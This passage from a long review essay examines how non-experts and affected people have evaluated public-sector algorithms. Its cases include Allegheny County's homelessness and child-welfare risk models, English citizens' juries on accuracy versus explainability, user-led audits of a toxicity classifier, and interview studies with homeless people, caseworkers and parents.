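That is still a problem for any agency that wants to treat approval as consent. If 70% of residents say they like a rule and the typical resident gets half the quiz wrong, the agency doesn't know what the 70% agreed to. It could ask a few test questions and report approval separately for people who pass. But people with less schooling would fail more often, so the agency would be discarding the views of many of the people affected. Improving the explanation first would be better. Saha and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes with a fixed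 text and had nobody to ask. People might score very differently if a caseworker or chatbot could answer their follow-up questions.

### Judging a child protection model

Allegheny County also uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) built an interface for asking non-experts what would make such a model fair. They tried it on 12 people: eight social work students, five of whom had worked as social workers, and four parents. (This is not the Cheng of the housing study.)

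Each person spent about 90 minutes on a video call, thinking aloud while a researcher watched. The cases were synthetic, modeled on the county's data, and the interface marked each one as high or low risk. Participants compared cases in pairs, sorted them by similarity, and looked at charts of the model's accuracy for different groups. The researchers also asked about three fairness rules for each of five characteristics: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged abuser's gender.

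Participants gave 60 answers on each rule. They endorsed equalized odds in 40 of them, demographic parity in 26, and leaving the characteristic out of the model in 25. They split six to six on leaving out race, as the county's housing model does. People on both sides worried about discrimination. One parent thought that including race would let racism into the scores, while a student wanted the model to include a family's race so that it could correct for bias.

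Some of the reasons were good technical criticism. One student with casework experience objected to requiring equal rates of high-risk predictions across age groups. She pointed out that fewer adults see children under five because they aren't in school, and that older children may generate more reports without suffering more abuse. Because she knew how reports reach the hotline, she was able to identify the difference between a proxy outcome and actual harm. She also wanted to know where the model was less accurate, so that staff could find out why, and worried that forcing the error rates to match would hide those differences.

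The counts of people's answers are much less reliable than the reasons they gave, because they understood the questions differently. One question was whether a fair algorithm should flag equal shares of each group. Some people took this to mean whether equal shares would be enough to make the algorithm fair, while others took it to mean whether equal shares were necessary, or whether someone should force the algorithm to produce them. One parent called the question "weird" because answering no seemed to mean that a fair algorithm shouldn't have equal rates. Two people with the same opinion could therefore give opposite answers. Saha and colleagues' quiz would not have detected this, since a person can understand a rule and still misread a question about it.

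Participants also struggled when cases differed in several ways at once. One participant counted the features pointing in each direction and went with a two-to-one majority. The task was simpler than real screening, which uses more than 100 facts. Cheng and colleagues left out most of these to avoid overwhelming people.

All 12 participants agreed on only one of the 14 fixed pairs of cases, giving priority to the more serious allegation. At least ten agreed on five, and there was no majority on three. When the cases differed only in the child's age, six participants put the younger child first and five treated the two alike.

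The researchers suggest feeding such choices back into a model, so that if people rank case A above case B, the model has to give A the higher score. But when people disagree this often, someone must first decide whether to settle the disagreement by a vote or by more discussion. The experiment shows that a dozen people can supply usable reasons in an hour and a half, but it can't establish what parents in general want. For ethical reasons, the team did not include any parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system.

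### Five days with expert witnesses

Two citizens' juries in England gave people far more time. A citizens' jury is a group of residents who spend several days hearing evidence on a policy question and discussing it, then reach conclusions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, commissioned these two jointly with a health research center in Manchester. At the time, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, were writing guidance on how organizations should explain AI decisions to the people affected.

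van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe how it worked. The organizers advertised mainly on a job website and received 451 applications. They picked 18 jurors for Manchester and 18 for Coventry, matching the population of England as closely as they could on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the jurors' comfort with automated decisions to the results of a national survey, and telephoned applicants to exclude anyone with expertise or a special interest. Jurors got £500 for the five days, plus £25 for expenses.

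For the first two days, jurors heard from four experts. One explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, one covered the law, one argued for accuracy and one argued for explanations. An independent panel of three had checked the materials for bias. Jurors then chose among three imaginary systems for each of four uses of AI. System A was 75% accurate, and people could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was 85% accurate, and people could know which facts mattered but not how they affected the result. System C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows.

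| Decision | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job candidates | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors wanted the right answer quickly and thought a patient could do little with the reasons. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order the balls came out. In the other two cases, jurors thought an explanation would let a person challenge the decision, improve their chances next time, or check for bias. When the ICO asked about AI decisions in general, no juror wanted an explanation in every setting.

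Jurors also found a statistical problem. Patients have to be fairly well to receive a kidney, so a system trained on past transplants would have little data on sicker patients and could underestimate how well they would do with one. Specialists worry about the same kind of gap in data. The jurors needed no mathematics to see it, though they had already spent days hearing about AI.

The two juries agreed closely except on hiring. Manchester's votes split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, even though both juries had the same materials and facilitators. If an agency had run only one jury, its impression of what the public wants in hiring would have depended on the city.

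It's harder to say how much the jurors learned. A juror in Coventry said on the website of the Jefferson Center, which facilitated the sessions, "now I feel like quite an expert." But in Saha and colleagues' second survey, participants' sense that they understood did not predict how well they understood, and van der Veer and colleagues report the jurors' votes and reasons but no test scores. Shen and colleagues have proposed testing people before and after they deliberate, to see whether the discussion changes their decisions. The organizers asked jurors beforehand how comfortable they were with automation, to balance the juries, but the paper doesn't report whether that comfort changed afterward.

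The ICO used the results in planning its guidance. Jurors and policymakers met to discuss the results in May 2019, according to HERC, a health data research center in Manchester. The next month, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) made context one of three principles for the guidance and proposed a list of explanation types from which organizations could choose one to suit the decision. The report linked both the principle and the list to the finding that jurors wanted different things in different settings.

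Some jurors had said that patients might not understand an explanation or might get it at a bad moment. The ICO and the Turing Institute replied that such patients might still want other information, such as how the system had been tested for safety, and the regulator did not treat the medical votes as permission to tell patients nothing. Van der Veer and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion from the same votes, arguing that a blanket legal right to an explanation may go against what citizens prefer.

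This is a good example of feedback reaching decision-makers while a decision was still open, but the decision concerned general advice to organizations. Nobody asked the jurors whether a particular hospital or police force should use a particular system. The guidance, ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has been under review since a new data law took effect in June 2025.

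### Looking for faults

Non-experts can also check what a system does without learning how it works inside. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) had 17 people with no technical training audit Perspective API, which publishers use to flag toxic comments. Technical experts had already audited it, so the researchers could compare the two sets of results.

One person can't read the thousands of comments involved in such an audit, so Lam and colleagues built a tool called IndieLabel. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps. The user rates about 20 comments from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool then estimates how that user would rate all the others, using the ratings that many individuals gave when developers trained the system. Next, the user picks a topic and sees where the system's ratings differ from their own predicted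 ones. They choose examples, write down what is wrong, and produce a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The participants found the same kinds of problems as the experts had. They also raised some that had received less attention: the system missed veiled hate, and it flagged slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed. This is good evidence that people notice faults that specialists don't think to look for. The participants didn't always agree, though. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether.

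The method suits toxic comments because anyone can read a comment and form an opinion, and people's opinions are the only standard. A housing score differs because no one can tell from an applicant's record whether the person will be in jail within a year, so a user who disagrees with the jail model may just be wrong. The same tool could work for the value choices in Allegheny's system. Residents could compare 20 pairs of invented applicants, say who in each pair should get the unit, and then see where the county's weights would lead to a different choice.

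The approach has spread since then. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance has released IndieLabel publicly, and AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* calls for many more methods that make audits easier to take part in. *MonitrLLM* (2026) similarly lets a community evaluate language models by what its members were trying to do and whether it worked. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project to design auditing tools with teachers in Hawai'i, describes how best to support such auditors as an open problem.

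Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, applied the idea of lay auditing to government. They recruited 110 people online and asked each to assess up to three of 13 imaginary AI systems, most of them for public services, such as one that ranked applicants for public housing. Participants read what the system did and what data it used, then rated how risky a mistake would be and ticked the groups it might harm. The team compared the answers with its own judgments.

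People distinguished between the systems, giving software for detecting immigration fraud an average of 4.3 on a five-point scale and software for managing renewable energy 3.2. Their ratings also rose with the researchers' ratings of severity, but only by 0.14 for each point, which would add a little over half a point from the least severe system to the most severe.

People had mixed success identifying who might be harmed. In about 82% of responses, they ticked at least one group that the researchers had listed as potentially harmed, and for the housing algorithm everyone did. That is an easy test, because anyone who ticks several boxes is likely to include a listed group. On average, people found only about half of the listed groups, and they often missed parents and older or younger people.

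The same participants also gave puzzling answers about fairness. Ninety percent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet almost half agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those things. At least 39% must have agreed with both statements. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people weren't sure what a "main goal" was. That explanation is likely, and Cheng and colleagues had the same trouble with their questions about fairness rules. An agency that asked only one of the two questions would have thought it had a clear answer.

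Jackson and colleagues conclude that community audits of public algorithms are feasible, although their participants never saw a real system's outputs or a record of its errors. The participants judged what was at stake if a system failed, which helps an agency decide how much scrutiny to apply. Lam and colleagues' participants had a harder task and produced something a developer could act on.

### Who chooses the question

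In all of these experiments, researchers had already chosen the system and the task, but citizens facing a real public project have to start much earlier. In *Yea or Nay*, a workshop paper without experimental data, Liu and Xiao (2025) go through the standard steps of policy analysis and ask where people would get stuck.

In September 2024, California's governor announced that the state would explore using generative AI to address homelessness. One response on social media was "generate some homes dude." Others told the state to build affordable housing and control rents. Wynne's account of public disputes would predict this reaction, but none of the quizzes or juries had a way to record it.

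Some difficulties that Liu and Xiao identify have little to do with statistics. People may not know much about homelessness in their area, and "AI" could mean anything from a prediction model to a chatbot on officials' computers. The promised benefits are often vague. If a plan to reduce homelessness doesn't say by how much, nobody can judge whether it succeeded. Testing the system is hard even for experts, because a developer's results on general benchmarks may not hold under local conditions. Once the system is running, the public also needs some way to find out whether it worked, and to have it changed or stopped if it didn't.

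An agency could remove several of these obstacles by stating a measurable goal, listing the alternatives it considered and publishing results. If people still couldn't give useful feedback, that would be stronger evidence than a low quiz score that non-experts can't assess the algorithm.

### Scores, samples and briefings

A quiz score is a poor measure of policy judgment. The student who noticed that few adults see small children was reasoning about how reports arise, and no question in Saha and colleagues' quiz would have measured that. The quiz works best for detecting when people endorse or reject a rule they have misunderstood.

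Most of the participants also had nothing at stake. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that paid online workers were standing in for people who live with these systems. The jurors matched the census fairly well, but they had all answered an advertisement and could spare five days. A low average score in a general online panel suggests that an agency's leaflet will confuse many readers. But it is weak evidence against the value of situated knowledge, because someone who has never applied for public housing, for example, has none to contribute about it.

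The briefing can also influence the answers. For example, the organizers of the citizens' juries told jurors that more accuracy meant less explanation. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge that some experts consider this a false choice, because there are ways to explain very accurate systems. A simple model is also sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. Allegheny's housing models are fairly simple, so a jury on that tool might not have had to choose between accuracy and explanation.

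The size of the accuracy gap also mattered. System A would misdiagnose 250 out of 1,000 patients, and System C only 50. Most people would give up an explanation to prevent 200 mistakes, but the votes don't show whether they would do so to prevent ten. The ICO and the Turing Institute also concede that their wording may have led jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision. Some of the industry representatives who later discussed the results doubted that jurors would have voted the same way if asked to imagine a wrong diagnosis.

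The witnesses also differed. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports people after a stroke. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than live with the results. Part of the difference between medicine and the other settings could therefore come from who was speaking. It isn't clear how this affected the votes, since a rejected job applicant might have made explanations seem even more important.

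Running two juries did not protect against any of this, because both got the same briefing. An online study, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar result, but it adds little support. Its participants also read that a more accurate AI is often less explainable, and they had to pass a comprehension check before using a slider to trade accuracy against explainability.

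Jackson and colleagues' briefing pushed in another direction. Participants watched a video about AI bias, and the team excluded anyone who got either of two questions about it wrong. The rest saw sample answers from a fictional social worker who worked on housing insecurity, and 74% then rejected the idea that AI should rely only on objective data. They may well have believed this already, and the experiment can't rule that out because it had no comparison group that saw neither the video nor the sample answers.

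An agency could easily add a comparison group by giving half its participants one briefing and half another. For example, one briefing could open with an applicant whom the score had missed, and the other with the county's accuracy figures. Opinions that were the same in both groups would deserve more weight than opinions gathered after a single briefing.

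## Interview studies with people whom the algorithms affect

Few participants in the experiments had anything to gain or lose from the systems they judged, but Kuo and colleagues spoke to people who did. They held 21 one-to-one sessions about the Pennsylvania housing algorithm with 12 people who had been homeless (five still were), five workers at non-profit services, and four county outreach workers who ran the algorithm for their job. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, and each participant got $60.

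The algorithm that Kuo and colleagues call "HAA" appears to be the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), judging mostly by their reference list. They took the system's details from technical reports that the county had published, and the reports they cite are about the Allegheny tool, as are the FAQ and focus group report they cite elsewhere. The model they describe also predicts the same three events as the AHA, and they once write "alt AHA" where their pseudonym would be "alt HAA".

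### How the sessions worked

People can object to a proxy outcome only if they know about it. Allegheny's design choices were public only in long technical reports, and many homeless people have trouble reading, so the researchers turned the reports into eight comicboards, which are short comic strips with a panel left blank. Each board covered one stage of the system's design: the problem, the task, the data, the model, training, testing, deployment and feedback. County staff checked the boards for accuracy.

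The board on the model dealt with the choice of proxy outcomes, and a session went through it in five steps:

1. The opening panels introduced a character of no stated gender and set up the choice. The model needs something to predict as a sign that a person will come to harm without a home.
2. The next panel was blank, with an open question, and the participant suggested what the model should use.
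3. The researcher shared a few anonymous answers from earlier sessions. A homeless person could respond to a county worker's idea this way without having to face a county worker.
4. The researcher revealed the last panel, which showed what the county had actually chosen.
5. The participant compared the county's choice with their own.

Asking for ideas before revealing the design gave people a chance to propose something the county hadn't considered. The board on the problem had no official answer. It came last because the researchers wanted people to understand the system before discussing whether it was the right response to homelessness. But by then, participants had spent most of the session finding fault with the system.

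The boards also steered the discussion in places. The board on data included details meant to prompt discussion of whether the training data represented local homeless people. Participants heard a selection of each other's answers, so when several of them made the same point, they may not have thought of it independently. Kuo and colleagues mostly write "some" or "several" and rarely give counts.

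Recruitment also shaped the results. A county analyst put the researchers in touch with the outreach team's supervisor, who passed the invitation to the workers. The workers were critical even though their interviews took place in a county building. The homeless participants were recruited through county workers and service providers, so they were already in contact with services. The study therefore probably missed people who avoid public services, and participants worried that the algorithm missed them too.

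### Doubts inside the county

The outreach worker who expected no public feedback on the algorithm did think people could comment on their experience of a housing program. County workers said this kind of skepticism was common in their organization. But all four county workers did street outreach, so the study has only secondhand evidence about the analysts and managers who control the algorithm's design.

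One worker said that the developers had told the supervisor "don't ask what's in the sausage," although published reports already described the model's main components. This worker had to tell applicants their scores but knew less about the model than anyone who had read those reports. After the session, the worker planned to be more open with applicants about what their scores meant.

Participants remembered more openness when the old questionnaire was in use. One provider said that staff and providers had met at least once a year to discuss which questions to add. Before the algorithm's launch, the county held focus groups and information sessions, but a county worker and a provider both said they had heard nothing afterward. The county still ran regular feedback sessions on its programs, but these usually avoided topics that seemed too technical. All 21 participants wanted regular opportunities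 to comment on the algorithm.

The outreach worker who doubted that the public had anything to say about the algorithm was not a statistician either, but later made several of the most precise criticisms in the study.

### What participants criticized

Some participants rejected the goal of ranking people at all, as Wynne would have predicted. One said that everyone has a right to housing. Another, who was homeless at the time, asked what more the county needed to hear before it considered them important enough to live somewhere. But participants generally agreed that, while housing is scarce, the most vulnerable people should come first.

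More of the criticism was about how the county defines vulnerability. A formerly homeless participant thought the model favored people who cause problems for others over people who suffer quietly. A provider pointed out that psychiatric hospital stays are expensive and suspected that the model measured costs to powerful institutions more than harm to people. The developers' check against deaths partly answers this, because it suggests that high scores reflect real danger as well as expense. But someone who is robbed or assaulted and tells nobody costs the county nothing and gains no points. The interviews can't establish whether the county chose these events to save money.

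County workers said that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. If so, the model's proxy outcomes include some visits that have nothing to do with illness. Whether that is a fault depends on the model's goal, since a person who spends the night in a hospital waiting room to keep warm has a fairly strong claim to a home.

The skeptical outreach worker described the opposite error. Someone who has gone to the emergency room every week for two years may stop going and move into a tent, where their health is probably worse. The model would count the missing visits as an improvement. The worker thought that dropping out of a service could be a stronger sign of vulnerability than continuing to use it.

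Several participants explained why people drop out. One man went to a hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times, apparently because his record suggested he might have drugs. A woman said her cancer treatment was delayed because staff assumed she wanted free opioids. A provider worried about people who ate from garbage cans, or slept beside busy roads so the traffic would drown out the voices in their heads, but never went into a psychiatric hospital.

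Providers also worried about people with few records, such as young adults and the newly homeless. One said that a 25-year-old woman alone on the street for the first time would score "like a zero or one", although she could be in far more danger than a man who had lived outside for years. (The lowest possible score is 1.) The provider overlooked the alternative questionnaire for people who are new to the county's records. The objection is stronger for a lifelong resident who has stayed away from hospitals and jails, because that person's file is old enough for the model but has almost nothing in it.

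Participants disagreed about whether the model should consider race, which it leaves out. A provider asked how the county could call a score equitable if it ignored the discrimination Black people face every day. Several homeless participants preferred a process that ignored race, including an African American participant who said that everybody has their battles. The students and parents in Cheng and colleagues' child welfare experiment split evenly on the same question. Since affected people hold both views, an agency can't settle the question by saying that it has listened to them.

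Others thought the model would go out of date. The skeptical outreach worker said the applicants were changing, because the county used to house people who phoned in and had since become better at finding people who never phoned. A woman facing homelessness for a second time made a similar point about the cost of living. Their concerns were reasonable, since the developers had trained the model on assessments from 2016 and early 2017. The woman's own records were also out of date. She had first become homeless after growing up in foster care, and her problem was now her health, but she couldn't reach anyone when she called the county to update her information.

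Workers who disagreed with a score could do little about it. They could use the alternative questionnaire, but one said "we're really not supposed to do that." The same worker had filed a priority request for a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and scored 3. Participants wanted the county to train staff to overrule scores and give them more authority to do so. But giving the questionnaire more weight also carries a risk. One formerly homeless participant said they had got housing because they were good at taking tests.

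The last complaints were about what happens after a person is scored. County workers said that some people who scored 10 went into programs with little support, because those programs had more openings, and that the experience traumatized some of them. Participants wanted each person to have a plan after moving in. They also suggested better uses for the county's data. Several homeless participants wanted a computer to tell them which services they qualified for, and a county worker asked why people had to keep repeating their life stories to new staff when the county already had the information.

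### Which criticisms the county could check

Kuo and colleagues' interviews support their conclusion that people without any knowledge of AI can give specific, critical feedback if someone equips them to. The researchers didn't test whether the feedback was correct, but the county could check much of it against its own records.

| Claim | Who made it | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Some people visit emergency rooms to escape the cold | County workers | Diagnoses on cold nights compared with mild ones |
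| People who stop using a service may be worse off than those who continue | A county worker | Deaths and later hospital stays in both groups |
| People who distrust hospitals score too low | Homeless participants, a county worker | Street medics' own assessments compared with scores |
| The model gets less accurate as programs and costs change | A county worker, a homeless participant | AUC and precision for each year's applicants |
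| Applicants can game the alternative questionnaire | A formerly homeless participant | Answers compared with official records |
| People with a 10 do badly in low-support programs | County workers | Returns to homelessness, by score and program |

Recalculating the AUC each year is routine, but comparing deaths is hard because only about 1.5% of the adults in the developers' data died within a year. If the county identified 50 people who had stopped going to the emergency room, it would expect fewer than one death among them at the average rate. Even triple the risk would mean only about two deaths, too few to distinguish from chance, so the county could need years of data to confirm something an outreach worker noticed in months.

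Data can't settle whether to count race, whether to rank people at all, or how much a jail booking should matter. The man's account of the three searches explains how a very sick person can end up with a short medical record, but the county would have to find out how often that happens.

The table also shows that most of the comments about how records go wrong came from staff and providers, who made up nine of the 21 participants. The homeless participants said more about the goal, fairness and their own treatment, though the woman with the outdated file also identified two weaknesses in the data. Collins and Evans would expect this difference, because a worker sees the scores of many applicants and an applicant sees only one. An agency therefore couldn't get the same criticism by interviewing only applicants, or claim to have heard from applicants after interviewing only staff.

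The objections remained after the researchers explained the algorithm. Two providers said they understood it much better after the session but trusted it less, and some providers then contacted the county to ask for improvements. Skeptics who think opposition comes from ignorance would have expected the reverse. The evidence is limited because the researchers wrote the explanation and didn't test anyone's understanding. Kuo and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison with ordinary interviews, which would help separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of spending two hours considering possible faults.

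### Follow-up studies of homeless services

Representatives of the local homeless community later approached some of the researchers about the algorithm's failures. This led to a second study, *AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024). Two service providers joined the team as co-authors and collected 45 accounts of people the algorithm had apparently harmed. The team sorted these into seven kinds of failure and wrote an invented story about each, again as a comic strip.

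The researchers showed the stories to 22 people: 11 who had been homeless, eight workers and providers, and three policy advocates. Because participants saw the failures before they commented, their agreement doesn't show that they would have found the same faults on their own. The 45 accounts came through the co-authors' personal contacts, so they can't show how often the algorithm fails.

The workshops were more useful for finding out how people cope with the algorithm. Some providers and workers had written their own assessment, which asked about dangers that might never lead to an emergency room visit, such as overdoses. Others took disputed scores to the county's case conferences, where staff discuss information the algorithm didn't include. One worker had stopped telling people that they didn't qualify and instead said, "Sorry, we just have too many people waiting." This is kinder,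 and it is also true, because there are too few units. But an applicant who hears it may never learn about the score and so have no reason to question it.

Participants also suggested some practical changes. A man who had come from another county had no local records, and another participant avoided emergency rooms because of the bill. One provider proposed counting visits from street medicine teams, who treat people outdoors, the same way as hospital visits, and said the teams already kept records. In the earlier interviews, however, a county worker and a provider had said that medical outreach teams didn't keep track of people's records. The county could ask the teams which account is right.

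Tang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can do little to intervene in the county's decisions. Their cards have since spread to other places. The Block Center for Technology and Society's *CommunityAI* describes training for social work students in Pittsburgh, partnerships in other states, and a chatbot for mental health workers in New Jersey, but mentions no change to the housing algorithm.

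Two studies focused on the people who run homeless services. Masrani, Messier and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services*, studied staff in emergency shelters, and *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) studied policymakers. The policymaker study also reviews the technical research on allocating housing fairly and notes that much of it involved no contact with the people who would use the tools or be affected by the results.

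### Why some parents rejected prediction altogether

Unlike a high score from the housing algorithm, which can get someone a home, a high score in child protection can lead to a visit from an investigator. Two interview studies with people who knew the child protection system reached very different conclusions about what those people wanted.

In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including families in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. The workshops took place in the United States in 2018, according to a page of the same title by Toi Āria, one of the research partners. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the agencies. They also objected to scores that counted a family's deficits and questioned whether the data was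 biased, according to *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020). Brown and colleagues recommended more transparency and better communication.

One scenario in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that transparency may not make people more comfortable. Participants approved of offering home visits to young mothers. But they thought it was threatening to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child to foster care, and more threatening if the figure was 4 in 5. They completely opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

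An agency that only wanted parents to feel comfortable could decide to offer the visits without mentioning the model, but then the parents couldn't give informed feedback. Comfort is therefore a poor goal for a consultation, though the developers of these systems have an obvious interest in making parents comfortable. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built Allegheny's housing model, lists the workshops among its projects in *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*.

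Stapleton, Lee and colleagues worked independently of any agency on *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), and asked whether such models should exist. They ran seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents whom an agency had investigated. Many belonged to both groups. Only two knew much about the technology. Each workshop began with a ten-minute explanation of the models, followed by an hour of discussion and 20 minutes of designing alternatives.

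Most participants opposed the models because they thought agencies punished families when they should have been helping them. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline, which led to an investigation, and the agency took her child. She expected that with a model, parents would have to fight a computer system as well as the agency. Caseworkers feared that if a child died after a worker had overruled a high score, everyone would blame the worker, and that workers might therefore follow the score to protect themselves.

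The head of a private child welfare agency, who had grown up in foster care, raised a technical objection. She said that if a family has had six open cases, the record shows six times when the system failed to help. On this view, the model uses the system's failures as evidence against the parents.

Allegheny County has accepted part of this reasoning. Its child abuse screening model originally predicted both new reports about a family and a child's removal from home. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions dropped new reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse. The document doesn't credit families with the idea. The model still predicts removal, which is also a decision the child welfare system makes about a family, so the objection still applies.

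Participants' fears about racial bias can be tested too. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) compared the Allegheny model's recommendations with what workers did between August 2016 and May 2018. If workers had always followed the model, they would have investigated 68% of Black children and 50% of white children who were the subject of a report. Workers who could see the scores investigated 50% of the Black children and 43% of the white children. These figures support both the parents' concern about the model on its own and the workers' claim that their judgment matters. They don't show whether the gap was larger or smaller before the county had a model.

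Participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops also suggested using the data to evaluate agencies and caseworkers, and building a tool to alert teachers and doctors when a family needed help more than a report. They wanted smaller caseloads and better training, and some wanted to give the money spent on models directly to families. At least ten objected to using demographics or ZIP codes. One mother said it was unfair to judge her as a parent by how many of her neighbors had open cases.

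That objection shows why an agency can't assume that feedback on one service applies to another. Allegheny's housing model uses the poverty rate in an applicant's ZIP code. If living in a poor area raises the score, it helps the applicant get a home, whereas in child protection it would make an investigation more likely. The same person could reasonably object to one use and accept the other.

The participants did not all agree. A state or local licensing official thought the models could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way. Two child welfare employees wanted to abolish the whole system but keep the tools, while a parent wanted to keep the system but abolish the tools. In the survey, 19 of 32 people disagreed that predictive tools would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use the models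 at all, which goes further than their participants did as a group.

The paper describes the workshops as having changed almost nobody's views, yet its appendix reports that 19 survey respondents moved from neutral to disagreement on this question. If both counts are right, everyone who opposed the models at the end had been undecided at the start. People may have formed a view because they had learned how the models work, or because they had spent 90 minutes with others who disliked them, which would be the group polarization that Sunstein warns about. The discrepancy could also be a reporting error. How much weight an agency should give the result depends heavily on which explanation is right.

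Recruitment probably also contributed to the opposition. Thirteen people came through an organization for parents with experience of the system, which also trains parent advocates, and its leaders helped run two of the workshops. These parents knew the system well, but others who had been through it might have been less critical. The researchers recruited few people who had been in foster care as children and none under 18, though these are the groups that missed cases harm most.

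Chouldechova co-wrote both studies, so the researchers' own views don't easily explain why the studies differ. The studies differed more in who took part and what was open for discussion. Brown and colleagues worked with an agency and asked about particular design choices. Stapleton and colleagues could ask whether to have a model at all, but they acknowledge that no agency had any reason to listen to the answer.

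Some participants suspected that even these workshops were for show. One, a psychologist and attorney, speculated that the models' inventors were behind the workshops and wanted to learn the objections in advance so they could resist them. The team had already explained that it was independent of any agency.

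## One county's record from 2020 to 2026

Allegheny County consulted homeless people about its housing algorithm before launching it. The county has since published their comments, its replies, an outside audit and the details of a major update. We can use the dates on these documents to roughly check whether the consultation was participation-washing. If it was, we would expect the county to have made only changes it had already planned.

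### Five focus groups in shelters

In January and February 2020, county staff held five focus groups with 29 people living in four homeless shelters. Two groups were for single people and those who had been homeless for a long time, two were for young people, and one was for families. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and each participant got a $15 gift card. *Report on Client Focus Groups* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020) summarizes the discussions and includes the facilitators' script.

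Most participants had been through the old questionnaire themselves and found it long and upsetting. Several had watched older people lose patience, and in one case hang up, when staff made them repeat themselves over the phone. But participants also saw some fairness in asking everyone the same questions, and wanted the new process to keep it.

Overall, they preferred the new process, provided that the county used accurate records and guarded against bias. They wanted to be able to check the county's information about them. A woman who had recently moved from another state pointed out that the county might have few or no records on someone like her. One participant said that people go to the hospital for different reasons, including shelter, and that the records might not show the difference. County outreach workers made the same objection in Kuo and colleagues' interviews, but this participant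 made it about six months before the tool launched.

These objections deserve more weight than the overall preference, because the script favored the new tool. The facilitators, who were county employees, told participants that the current process had limitations and that the new one would be simpler. If the discussion needed help, they could suggest advantages: fewer sensitive questions, shorter calls and a better chance of identifying the people at highest risk. They could also suggest two drawbacks, that people might feel less in control and that they might want to tell their story in more detail. Near the end, the facilitators were to say that the department expected the new process to be easier, less stressful and more accurate, and that experts had been "very supportive so far".

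Nothing in the script suggested that records might be wrong or that a hospital visit might be misleading, so participants probably thought of both problems themselves. The script also didn't name the three events the model predicts or include a question about whether a jail booking should count as much as a psychiatric hospital stay. Participants who said they preferred the new process may mainly have been choosing a short phone call over a 45-minute interview.

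Some participants may also have held back. The consent form stated that taking part would not affect anyone's services, but also that the interviewer had to report suspected child abuse. The department running the focus groups also oversees child welfare, so parents in the family shelter had a good reason to be careful about what they said.

The groups also met late in the tool's development. County staff had shown early modeling results to housing providers in December 2018. The developers dropped substance use from the predicted events in 2019, as Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (2020), an audit the county commissioned from the consulting firm Eticas. The other three events were already in place before anyone asked shelter residents for their views.

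### How the county replied

The county published its replies in August 2020, the month the tool launched.

| What participants said | What the county replied |
|---|---|
| The old questionnaire is long, repetitive and upsetting | The new tool will replace it |
| Records may be wrong or out of date | Staff already monitor the data, and clients can view their records and report errors through an online portal |
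| Newcomers may have no records | Staff will use a shorter questionnaire |
| A hospital visit can mean different things, and the tool may rely on stereotypes | Tests found no discrimination except in favor of disabled people, and staff will still use their judgment |

Participants also wanted to know where they stood on the waiting list. Almost six years later, in its January 2026 FAQ, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged this request and said it was "considering" how to share such information better.

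The questionnaire for newcomers is the most likely example of a change that came from feedback. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on its current web page about the tool that community concerns "resulted in" both the questionnaire and its checks on data quality. But the county told participants in its 2020 reply that the checks had existed "long before AHA was planned", which conflicts with crediting them to community concerns.

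The claim about the questionnaire may be true, but it is hard to give the focus groups credit. Castillo and colleagues finished their audit in March 2020, only weeks after the last focus group met, and they already described a second set of questions staff could use to produce an alternative score. Housing providers had been hearing about the tool since 2018 and may have raised the problem first.

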